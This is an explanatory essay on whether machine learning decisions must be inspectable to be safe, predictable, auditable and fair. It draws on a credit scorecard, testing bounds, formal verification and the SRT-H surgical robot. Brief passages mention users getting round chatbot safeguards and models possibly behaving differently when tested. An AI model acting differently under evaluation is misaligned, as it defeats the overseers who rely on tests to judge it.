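# Interpretability and value alignment: must machine learning decisions be inspectable to be safe, predictable, auditable and fair?

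## What does it mean to inspect a model's decision?

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Lenders use it to judge credit applications, hospitals to support diagnoses, and some courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The people who build such a system often cannot state the rule it derived. Many researchers, regulators and philosophers conclude that nobody should trust such a system with serious decisions until someone can inspect how it makes them. Their reasons concern safety, predictability, auditability and fairness, and each depends on what inspection involves.

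### Trained models and their rules

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) start with software that does not learn. Their example is a simplified autopilot that follows instructions written by a programmer to raise the nose when it drops and to roll slightly right when the plane banks left. After an incident, an engineer can find out which instruction caused each movement.

A linear model is one of the simplest models a computer can learn from data. Rudner and Toner's example predicts a salary from a person's age and years of schooling by multiplying each by a number and adding the results. Those numbers are the model's parameters, and training finds values that fit the salaries of people already on file. Anyone can see from the parameters how much an extra year of school adds to the prediction.

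A deep neural network chains together many layers of small calculations. When it gets a training example wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections (the weights) to reduce the error, and this is repeated over an enormous number of examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that general-purpose models have billions or trillions of parameters, which include these weights. Developers accept models this large because for many tasks nobody knows how to write a better set of rules. A surgeon, for example, can recognise an artery but cannot list the patterns of pixels that make up a picture of one.

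People often call such a network a black box. Rudner and Toner object that the phrase is slightly inaccurate, since researchers understand the mathematics and can look up every parameter. They lack a way to connect these millions of numbers to ideas they care about, such as why the network took a cat for a dog. A model can also be unreadable because a company keeps it secret, even if it is a very simple formula. A draft standard from the international standards organisations ISO/IEC (2025) distinguishes an opaque box, which has no intelligible rule in its structure, from a closed box, which shows outsiders only its outputs. The term "black-box model" covers both rules that are too complex for people to read and rules that someone is hiding.

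### What value alignment asks

Value alignment is the match between what a system does and what the people it serves or affects value, including aims that nobody wrote down. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found broad agreement on the general idea, but definitions that were diverse and often shallow. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a review of 94 papers by Smart and colleagues, in which 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences in place of values. This substitution matters in practice because a borrower may prefer the larger of two loans but value keeping the house more than either loan.

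Training needs a target that a computer can score. That target usually captures only part of what people want, and the aims it leaves out cause most of the problems. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. They call this gap between the written goal and the real one incompleteness, and argue that it creates the need for interpretability.

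### A robot that cuts and a model that lends

Suppose a surgical robot uses a neural network to label the tissue in view and decide where to cut next, based on input from cameras and force sensors. A surgeon stands by and can stop it. Its developers trained it to follow the lines that experienced surgeons had cut. The patient wants the tumour removed and also wants to keep the feeling in one hand, but the training target may not include that second goal.

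The other case is a model that refuses a loan. It estimates the chance of repayment from facts about an applicant and turns down anyone below a threshold. Here the rule can be short. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models by logistic regression, which is closely related to the linear model, and gives interpretability as a reason. A lender could also use a neural network, or buy a score whose formula the seller keeps secret.

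### What counts as understanding

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns its inputs into its outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim define it similarly, as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a human can understand. Neither definition specifies which human. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives a formal test that depends on the user. In this test, *m* is the model, *h* is the user's own reasoning, and τ translates the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable for that user if τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*)) for any input *x*. In other words, translating the model's answer gives the same result as translating the input and letting the user reason from there. Agreement on every possible input would be complete interpretability, but real models fall along a spectrum, and checking every input directly is not feasible.

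The field has not settled on this definition or any other. Lipton's main complaint is that "interpretability" has no single agreed meaning, although papers routinely call one model interpretable and another not. His literature survey found several different ideas under the one label, and sometimes conflicting motives for wanting interpretability. He recommends that anyone who claims a model is interpretable say in which sense, and then show it. The terminology was still unsettled a decade later. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants treated "interpretability" and "explainability" as interchangeable, while the others drew a distinction. In the published version of their standard, ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" and adopt explainability as the umbrella term.

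An inspectable model is simple enough in form that a person can read its rule directly. When the model is a black box, a separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation of its decision, for instance by pointing to similar past cases or highlighting part of an image.

A small invented scorecard shows what reading a rule is like. Suppose a lender computes

*z* = 2 − 0.8 × (late payments) − 3 × (debt ratio) + 0.1 × (average age of accounts in years),

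where the debt ratio is the share of available credit in use. Logistic regression converts *z* into a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and the lender approves anyone at 80% or above, which means a *z* of about 1.39. An applicant with one late payment, a debt ratio of 0.4 and accounts five years old on average gets *z* = 0.5, or 62%, and the lender refuses the loan. Without the late payment the figure would have been 79%, still just short. With the late payment but a debt ratio of 0.1, it would have been 80.2%, enough for approval.

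The formula gives a global understanding of the whole rule and how it treats everyone. The arithmetic for this applicant gives a local understanding of the reasons for one decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim also use a rejected loan to illustrate local understanding, and suggest that global understanding suits scientific work and the search for bias. The local account follows from the global one when a model is inspectable. A person faced with a black-box model may get only a local account, and must then ask how faithful it is, meaning how accurately it describes what the model computed.

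ISO/IEC's draft distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, from a justification, which gives information that would be enough to reach the same decision, whether or not it played any part. An applicant told "Your debt ratio was too high" cannot tell from that sentence alone which one it is. Lipton adds that people's explanations have much the same problem, since a surgeon may decide through one process and later explain the decision through another. Some researchers try to go beyond after-the-fact accounts of neural networks through mechanistic interpretability, which involves studying the internal parts and changing them to test which ones cause a behaviour.

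### Three senses of transparency

Lipton uses "transparency" to mean understanding how a model works, as opposed to receiving an explanation afterwards. He distinguishes types of transparency by what a person understands.

Simulatability concerns the entire model. A model is simulatable if a person could take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. The invented scorecard is simulatable, but a scorecard of the same type with five thousand inputs is not. This is why Lipton denies that linear models and decision trees are interpretable by nature; a compact neural network might be easier to follow than an unwieldy linear model or tree. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the whole tree may be too big to hold in mind even though any single case passes through only a few questions. A loan officer could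 then check one refusal by hand without understanding the lender's policy.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a plain meaning. "Number of late payments" has a plain meaning, but an input built by combining forty account records may not, and a model full of such inputs is not decomposable, however short its formula. Even a parameter with a plain meaning can mislead. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Someone who reads a single weight as a fact about the world may therefore get the direction of the relationship wrong.

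Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data. No such guarantee existed for deep networks when Lipton wrote. The proof for linear models gives some reassurance to a lender that retrains its scorecard every month, but it does not show whether the resulting weights are sensible or lawful.

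A surgical robot that relies on a large neural network fails the test of simulatability and offers little other transparency, except that its inputs are camera images, which a surgeon can look at and understand. Lipton counts understandable inputs in favour of deep networks, which tend to work on raw data, while linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match their performance.

### Four properties, and how to check them

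People usually want interpretability for the sake of something else. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat it as a way to confirm that a system has another property that is hard to measure directly, so it helps to say what would count as having each such property.

Safety is the avoidance of serious harm. Checking it requires naming the harm, setting a tolerable rate, such as a number of severed nerves per ten thousand operations, and counting how often the harm occurs. Mature safety-critical industries often use such thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances for general-purpose AI. The serious harms from a loan model come later and are harder to trace, as when a family defaults on a loan it should never have been given.

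A system is predictable if people can know in advance how it will act. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability more widely, as the extent to which people can anticipate outcomes such as performance and safety, for anything from a single query to the whole field. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a test of the narrower kind, called forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation, predict the model's output, and are scored on how often they predict it correctly. The output itself need not be right, so a robot that always cuts two millimetres too deep is still predictable. People can also forecast from a system's record alone. This is a form of behavioural evaluation, which judges a system only by its outputs on chosen inputs. Such forecasts can fail under distribution shift, when the cases a model meets in use differ from those it was trained and tested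 on.

Auditability is an outsider's ability to establish why the system acted as it did. An audit is an examination of the system against a stated standard by people who did not build it. To test auditability, one could give an outside team a past decision and the relevant records, then see whether they can find the cause and show that changing it changes the result. Much of auditability depends on things other than the model's form. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) includes access, openness, documentation and reproducibility in its idea of understanding a model. A secret scorecard lacks access and openness, so outsiders may learn no more from it than from a neural network.

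Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences between people or groups. An examiner can calculate how often a lender refuses men and women with similar finances, but whether a reason justifies any gap is a moral and legal judgement. The lender may also have left race out of the model but kept a proxy variable, an input that stands in for a protected trait, as a postcode can for race.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, anyone with a calculator can predict the invented scorecard's output, but the scorecard could still be unfair.

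### Who is asking

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) groups the demand for explanations by role, and the roles fit the two examples well. Developers want to debug, so the robot's developer needs to know whether the network finds the edge of a tumour from the tissue or from a clamp that happened to be next to it in the training images. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, written for a programme on the safety of autonomous systems, expects developers to need mainly global understanding, with local explanations for unusual cases.

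The surgeon needs to know when to take over, and has seconds to decide. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that someone at a bedside must understand an explanation quickly, while someone looking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours on one. A warning that the robot has rarely encountered tissue like this would help the surgeon more than a complete account of the network.

To consent to the operation, the patient needs to know what the robot may do without human approval and how often it has injured people. After an injury, the patient or the family wants to know why the robot cut where it did. Answering them requires a local explanation, and someone must have kept the relevant records.

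A refused applicant usually wants to know why the application was not approved and what would get it approved, and *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) includes both questions. For the applicant above, a debt ratio of 0.1 would change the decision. The applicant may also want to dispute the decision. Lipton argues that this requires an explanation based on claims that could turn out to be false, and a way to change the decision if they do. Unlike "insufficient creditworthiness", "one late payment" meets the first condition, because a bank statement can refute it.

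A regulator has to look beyond a single case, because one loan refusal may be defensible even if the pattern across fifty thousand is not. The regulator therefore needs the whole decision rule or a way to test it, along with documents on how the lender built and checked it. European law calls for this kind of material. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act uses "transparency" broadly, to include technical documentation and the information an organisation needs to interpret a system's output and use it properly.

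Information that helps one of these people can harm another. Lipton observes that borrowers can improve their credit rating without becoming more able to repay, for example by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. After reading the scorecard, the applicant with the debt ratio of 0.4 could get the loan by persuading a card company to quadruple a credit limit, while still owing as much as when the loan was refused.

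## Why might testing a system not be enough?

A lender can test a credit model on fifty thousand past applications, and a hospital can watch a robot complete thousands of practice operations, without anyone examining how either system makes decisions. Testing produces a number that a regulator can compare with a limit. In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that for some goals no set of tests is sufficient, and that people should examine the system's reasoning instead.

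### The argument from incompleteness

Nobody may be able to list every test that a semi-autonomous car needs, or every hidden factor that could make a credit score discriminatory. People then fall back on interpretability, Doshi-Velez and Kim write, because a person who sees the reasoning can check whether it is sound. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. People want some things from a system, such as safe operation or a fair loan decision, that they cannot fully write down or test.
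2. Training and testing check a system only against what someone has written down or tried, so a system can pass every test and still act against the rest.
3. People who can see the system's reasoning can recognise where it conflicts with what they want, including the part they never wrote down.
4. Some of these conflicts would do serious harm.

Conclusion: in such cases, people should be able to see the system's reasoning.

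The argument depends mainly on the premise that people can recognize a bad reason when they see one, even if they could not have listed it beforehand. For example, a reader of the invented scorecard from the previous section may notice that its points for older accounts count against recent immigrants, whose accounts are all new, even if the lender never thought to test for it.

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) argue in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that people who examine an interpretable model can spot quirks it picked up from its data and remove them. They also argue that a post-hoc explanation does not give the same assurance, because the explanation is not the rule that makes the predictions.

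Even if all the premises hold, they show only that inspection helps. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations "one of ways" to make the effects of such gaps visible, and Ward treats interpretability as one way to provide assurance. Anyone who claims that a system *must* be inspectable also has to show that no other method would be enough.

### Incompleteness and measurable uncertainty

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers who combine sensor readings to locate a missile remain unsure where it is, but they can calculate how unsure they are and plan for it. A lender can do the same with an applicant who has a 62% chance of repaying. More data or better sensors usually reduce this uncertainty. Incompleteness means that the problem statement leaves something out, which produces an error of unknown size. If a surgical robot's training target omits the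 feeling in the patient's hand, ten times as many recorded operations will only teach the robot to meet the same target more exactly.

Varshney and Alemzadeh similarly distinguish risk, where people know how likely each outcome is and can calculate the expected loss, from epistemic uncertainty, where they don't know the probabilities. They define safety as reducing both when the outcome is bad enough to count as harm. Their epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the world, whereas incompleteness can also be a failure to say what people want.

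Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which incompleteness arises:

- **Scientific understanding.** A researcher wants knowledge, but nobody can state completely what knowledge is, so nobody can make it a training target. The researcher can only ask for explanations and try to turn them into knowledge.
- **Safety.** For a complex task, nobody can list every scenario in which the system might fail. The robot will meet combinations of anatomy, bleeding and lighting that no test plan included.
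- **Ethics.** A lender may want a fair model but hold an idea of fairness too abstract to encode. Rules that protect named groups still leave room for biases that nobody considered. Researchers found gender bias in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, only after building them.
- **Mismatched objectives.** The system optimises a stand-in for the real goal. An automotive engineer may have a model that predicts engine failures when the real aim is to build a better car.
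- **Trade-offs.** Two goals may each be precise and still compete, as privacy does with accurate prediction, and people may have to settle the balance case by case. A lender that never records race protects privacy but makes discrimination harder to detect.

Testing may not be enough for two different reasons. Surgeons agree that a severed nerve is a failure, but they cannot try every case. With loans, people have not agreed on what would make a decision unfair. More trials or a mathematical proof might make up for the untested cases, but neither can provide a definition of fairness.

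### What a run without failures establishes

Suppose the robot completes *n* operations without severing a nerve. If its true failure rate is *p* and the operations are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n*, this bound is roughly 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 operations without a severed nerve, the bound is 2.95%, so the record is still compatible with one severed nerve in every 34 operations. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 operations with no failures, or about 4,740 with one failure.

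A system that passes a long test may still fail more often than its record suggests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a car which drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once per million miles. But at 95% confidence, such a test only rules out rates above about three failures per million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of finishing the test without a failure.

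Some failures are too rare to measure practically by testing. Measuring a probability near 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million independent runs, according to *SCARCE* (2026). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion as infeasible to estimate by plain sampling, and notes that large-scale use can make such events certain to happen eventually. If a lender decides five million applications a year with a model that makes a gross error once in 100,000, it should expect about fifty such errors a year.

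The bound covers only cases like those in the test. It assumes each trial is an independent draw from the cases the system will later handle. Three thousand loans from one boom year share the same economy, so they carry much less information than three thousand independent trials, and they reveal little about how the system would perform in a recession. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that rare combinations of inputs may be absent from the data even when it comes from the right population.

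A system can also change the conditions it operates in. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, and Dalrymple and colleagues give this as one reason to distrust the million-mile figure. Some users also look for failures. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

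The last limit is that testers must decide what counts as a failure before they can count failures, and a larger sample doesn't remove it. If the hospital records severed nerves but never asks patients about numbness, neither 2,995 nor three million operations without a recorded severed nerve would put an upper bound on the rate of numb hands.

Testing still catches things that inspection misses. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), which Doshi-Velez co-wrote, notes that some discrimination shows up only in aggregate, as when a lender approves more men than women even after other factors are accounted for. It recommends statistical evidence where people can define the outcomes completely and can accept some bad ones while they gather evidence, and explanation where the objective is unclear or the inputs may be wrong.

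### When nobody needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim say a system does not need to be interpretable if its errors have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated it in real use so thoroughly that they trust the system's decisions, even if the system is imperfect. They name advertising servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that work without human intervention. A badly chosen advert does little harm, but a collision is so serious that collision avoidance can qualify only under the second exception.

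They do not say how much study is enough, and one of their examples of a problem that nobody can fully test is credit scoring, which lenders have used for decades. The most likely explanation is that the goals differ. "Keep these two aircraft apart" is almost a complete statement of what everyone wants from collision avoidance, whereas people still disagree about what makes a credit refusal fair. If so, long study justifies an exception only when it has also settled what the system should do.

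Cost is another reason for exceptions. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* suggests that requiring a toaster to explain why it determined that the bread was ready might stop a company from offering the feature at all. But for loan approval, it says society may accept a slightly less accurate model if people can verify that it does not discriminate.

### Proving a property

Formal verification can go beyond testing without requiring anyone to interpret the model. It proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Aircraft collision avoidance is a standard problem in this field too. ACAS Xu, a set of networks for this task, has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list it among the year's benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

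Each task in that competition consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. The software must either prove that every permitted input gives a permitted output or find a counterexample. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, starts from a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed. If the final limits fall inside the permitted region, the property holds for every input in the range. If the limits are too loose to decide, the program splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again.

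A lender might want to prove that an extra late payment never raises an applicant's score. In the invented scorecard, the minus sign in front of 0.8 shows this. A neural network has no single sign to check, but a verifier could prove the same thing about it, and several of the competition's tasks involve properties of this kind. In this case, a proof gives the lender an assurance that would otherwise require an inspectable model.

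Network size remains a serious obstacle to verification. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, while general-purpose models have billions or trillions. One benchmark used vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network, that its designers had cut down to two or three layers. These networks labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The verifiers had to show that a label would stay the same if the pixels changed by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. Ladner and colleagues write that verification "remains an open problem". Progress may speed up, since two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, to build the second-placed program in two months.

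Even with better software, a person would still have to decide what to prove, by writing *A* and *B* in the form that every such theorem takes, "for all inputs that satisfy *A*, the output satisfies *B*". The incompleteness argument starts from goals for which nobody can write *B*. A verifier might prove that slight changes in brightness never make the robot relabel a nerve as fat, but this would not show that "nerve" was the right label. Proving that the patient will keep the feeling in one hand would require a formal definition of that feeling and a model of how each cut affects it.

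Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide mathematical guarantees of safety. This requires a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier, and they acknowledge that any proof holds only relative to that model and specification. They consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people dispute the borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may track it well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises the substitute.

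One of their replies is that engineers can write a conservative specification, which demands more than safety needs but is easier to state. For the robot, this might be a rule that the blade never leaves the area the surgeon has outlined. Such a rule would prevent many injuries without defining everything a patient values. A conservative specification for fair lending seems harder to write, because a lender could satisfy a rule against treating groups differently by refusing everyone.

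Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal objective somewhere, and that AI systems could help people draft and criticise specifications. Inspection is largely an exception to the first point, because a person can read a scorecard and object to one of its terms without having written a specification first.

### Estimating rare failures

A heuristic argument aims for a reasoned estimate instead of a proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) start from a common habit among mathematicians, who treat two events as independent and multiply their probabilities when they don't know how the events are related. Their example is pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, so a first estimate of the probability that both members of a pair are prime is 1/(ln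 *N*)². The same reasoning fails badly for neighbouring numbers, because one of the two is always even. A heuristic estimate may therefore need to be revised when someone notices a connection.

Suppose the robot can injure a patient only if its camera and its force sensor fail together, and each fails once in 1,000 operations. If the failures are independent, the expected rate is one injury in a million operations. Confirming that rate directly would take about three million operations without an injury, while checking each sensor separately would take only a few thousand trials. But if a spurt of blood can disable both sensors, the failures are not independent, and the true injury rate could be far higher.

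Researchers hope to make such estimates from a network's own weights. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the quantity they want as

Pr[*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1], with *x* drawn from *D*,

where *M* is the model, *D* describes the inputs it will receive, and *C* equals 1 when an output is of the unwanted kind. They studied outputs of small language models with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. With the 65,536 runs they allowed, plain sampling would almost always have returned an estimate of zero. Extrapolating from the models' internal values worked better. Searching for inputs that trigger the output, then correcting for how unusual those inputs are, worked better still.

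*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate a network's expected output without running any inputs through it. The method calculates how the values in the network are distributed, layer by layer. With about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with an error under 30%. However, the networks had random weights, and the method has no good guarantees for trained ones, so a hospital could not yet apply it to a surgical robot.

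It would also need formal definitions of *C* and *D*. For the robot, *D* would have to describe the camera images from all future operations, and *C* would have to define injury. Heuristic arguments therefore need the same missing specification as proofs, although they don't have to provide certainty. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) suggests that, unlike inspection, such arguments might cover behaviour that has no explanation short enough for a person to understand. It also proposes using them to flag inputs that a model handles in an unusual way. This might catch a failure nobody had defined, but the method is still a proposal.

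Whoever supplies the arguments can also distort the result. Christiano and colleagues show that someone who wants to mislead can select valid heuristic arguments that move an estimate further from the truth, which is impossible with valid proofs. A manufacturer that chose which arguments to submit to a regulator could make its robot look safer than it is.

Inspection doesn't measure how often a system fails or guarantee that it won't, but it can identify a property to check by testing or proof. For example, if someone reading the scorecard notices the effect of account age on recent immigrants, the lender can specify a limit on that effect, test whether the model stays within it on past applications and, if the model is small enough, try to prove that it does so for every possible applicant.

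## What could inspection add to the safety of a surgical robot?

People may be able to inspect parts of a surgical robot's system, even though they cannot read its neural networks as they can a credit scorecard. SRT-H, a research robot from Johns Hopkins and Stanford, is a useful test case because one part of it sends instructions in words to the part that moves the arms. Most robots in operating theatres have no such instructions to inspect, since a surgeon controls all their movements.

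### Remote control and autonomy

According to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), almost a quarter of operations in the United States use robots, and a surgeon controls every movement those robots make. In this arrangement, called teleoperation, the surgeon moves a pair of hand controls at a console, and the instruments inside the patient copy the motion. Some teleoperated robots look more independent than they are. In a trial described in UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, surgeons remotely steered two humanoid robots that stood side by side and operated on a live animal.

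An autonomous robot computes its own movements. Researchers often grade surgical autonomy by analogy with self-driving cars. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* gives the six-level scale, which runs from level 0 (fully manual) to level 5 (complete autonomy). *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) concerns levels 2 and 3, where a robot carries out limited tasks under supervision. It divides control into generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The robot may help with all four, but the surgeon chooses which task comes next, can override the robot at any moment and remains responsible for those choices.

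Clinical practice in late 2026 is mostly well below that. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* reports that most commercial systems are still at level 0. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of autonomous assistants and found that most of the technology had not reached patients. About 70% of the studies were about guiding the camera, and 62% used artificial models of the body. Removing tumours is harder. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) lists only three studies in which a robot autonomously removed a three-dimensional tumour-like mass. A hospital therefore cannot yet buy the tumour-cutting robot imagined earlier. Experts at a medical robotics workshop expect people to keep leading complex operations for the foreseeable future (*Final Report for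 the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*, 2026).

### How SRT-H works

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to close and cut two tubes, the cystic duct and the cystic artery. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) automated this step on organs taken from pigs. The step consists of 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then places three clips on the left tube and cuts it, returning to a starting position after each clip and after the cut. It repeats these eight clipping, cutting and returning tasks on the right tube.

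Two neural networks control the robot described in *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. A high-level model uses the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body, to issue new instructions every three seconds. A low-level model combines an instruction with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the instruments to produce roughly the next two seconds of movement.

The high-level model outputs a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that determines which of the two the low-level model receives. If the flag is on, the arm follows the correction; otherwise it continues with the task.

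Both networks learned by imitating people. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which consists of more than 18,000 short demonstrations on 34 pig organs, about 20 hours in total. In about 5,155 of them, the operator deliberately started from a bad position, as if a grasp had missed, and then showed how to recover.

Kim and colleagues then tested the robot on eight organs that were not in its training data. It completed all 17 tasks on each one, with human help only to load the clips and change the tools. It also corrected its own mistakes. Videos on the researchers' project page, *SRT-H* (2025), show the clip applier overshooting its target, the grasper missing the gallbladder and the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once. Each time, a corrective instruction fixed the movement.

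In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved its instruments less than an expert surgeon did, and more smoothly, but it was nearly 41% slower. The researchers had modified its instruments to make the movements without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon could work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore measured how the robot moved and did not count injuries.

After eight successes in eight attempts, the 95% upper bound on the robot's failure rate is still 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%. Each task in an operation is another chance to fail. If every task succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 16% of operations would fail at some task, yet the robot would still have a 25% chance of completing eight operations in a row.

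Even the 31% figure applies only to organs like those in the test. Organs on a bench do not move with a patient's breathing, and the researchers used red dye to simulate blood. The robot performed well with the dye, which was absent from its training, but dye does not reproduce an artery that keeps bleeding.

### What the instructions reveal

Axel Krieger, the study's senior author, told Medical Design Briefs, a trade magazine, that a robot working silently would leave the surgeon unsure what it would do next. SRT-H can announce that it will place a clip on the artery, and the surgeon can answer, "No, clip the duct first." During training, researchers used such corrections to improve the high-level model.

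These instructions have an advantage over post-hoc explanations because they help cause the robot's movements. Each is an input to the low-level model, so changing the words can change what the arm does. Kim and colleagues also tested versions of the robot without corrective instructions and without the two-level structure, and concluded that the two-level design helped the robot recover better from mistakes.

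*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* goes further and concludes that the language interface makes the robot's decisions interpretable. This is true only of the choice of step. A surgeon who reads "Place second clip on left tube" learns what the robot is about to attempt, but not why it treats the first clip as secure, why the arm approaches from one side, or why it stops a millimetre short. The low-level network computes the arm's movements from pixels, and nobody can read that calculation as a set of reasons.

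In the robot's instruction, "left tube" refers to a position in the picture. Hansen and colleagues write that this tube is "typically" the cystic duct, but a surgeon who reads the phrase as the name of an anatomical structure may think the robot has knowledge of anatomy that it lacks. In a patient whose artery crosses the duct, "left tube" might not clearly identify either one.

The high-level model also makes mistakes. It predicted the next step with 97% accuracy and the correction flag with 95%, but it chose the right correction from 18 options only 70% of the time. The robot still succeeded on all eight organs, probably because another instruction follows three seconds later and a poor correction can often be undone. A surgeon could not rely on undoing a mistake next to a living artery, where a single wrong movement might cause serious bleeding.

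### When the plan and the movement disagree

In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) study robots that take instructions in ordinary language and perform many kinds of task. They separate faults in a robot's plan from faults in its movements. A surgical robot might plan to cut a tube before clipping it, which anyone reading the plan could catch. But a robot can also cause damage while following a sensible plan. In their example, a robot picks up a bag of chips as intended but crushes the contents. Sometimes the plan and the movement contradict each other, which Sinha and colleagues warn complicates oversight and makes failures hard to anticipate.

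The video of the clip applier moving toward both tubes shows a disagreement of this kind. None of the 17 tasks the robot had learned involves clipping two tubes at once, so the movement matched none of them. A surgeon could have seen the mistake by watching the camera picture, but probably not by following only the task instructions.

*Do What You Say* (2025) traces such disagreements to training. Its robots write out a plan and then act on it, but they learn by copying demonstrations, and nothing in the training explicitly rewards them for matching the action to the plan. They may therefore move slightly inaccurately or, at worst, pursue a different goal. The paper proposes that the robot consider several candidate movements while it is running and favour one whose outcome would satisfy the written plan. A surgical robot would need to predict how soft tissue will stretch and slip to do this.

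Even if a robot's actions match its stated plan, the plan may not reflect how the robot reached its decision. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) treats agreement between plan and action as necessary but not sufficient, and checks every stage from what the robot observed to what it did. For example, a robot might state a plan to clip the left tube and carry it out, but locate the tube by an accidental feature of the image. It would then clip the correct tube only when that feature was present.

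Splitting a robot into a planner and a controller creates another risk. Sinha and colleagues value the split because it lets people read the high-level reasoning, but they point out that mismatches in timing or representation between the layers can cause unsafe behaviour that neither layer would produce alone. In SRT-H, for example, if tissue slipped just after an instruction, the arm could keep following that outdated instruction for up to three seconds.

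### Before approval

Reviewers can spend months assessing a robot before it reaches patients, and much of what they need is in the records of how its makers trained it. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. The training data therefore lack some of the cases in which a surgeon would need the most care. A person had already dissected the tissue to expose the duct and artery, and a third robotic arm held it still.

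According to the records, a clamp also stayed on the end of the cystic duct throughout to stop bile from leaking out. If the clamp was visible to the cameras, the network could have learned to find the duct by using the clamp as a cue. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a reviewer who reads about the clamp can ask for a test without one.

Inspectors can also use such records to correct a general description. Krieger told Medical Design Briefs that the system learned from videos of expert surgeons. But Hansen and colleagues report that the demonstrations were recorded by two research assistants without clinical jobs, whom a surgical resident had trained. One of them recorded about 94% of the demonstrations, so the robot may have picked up that person's habits.

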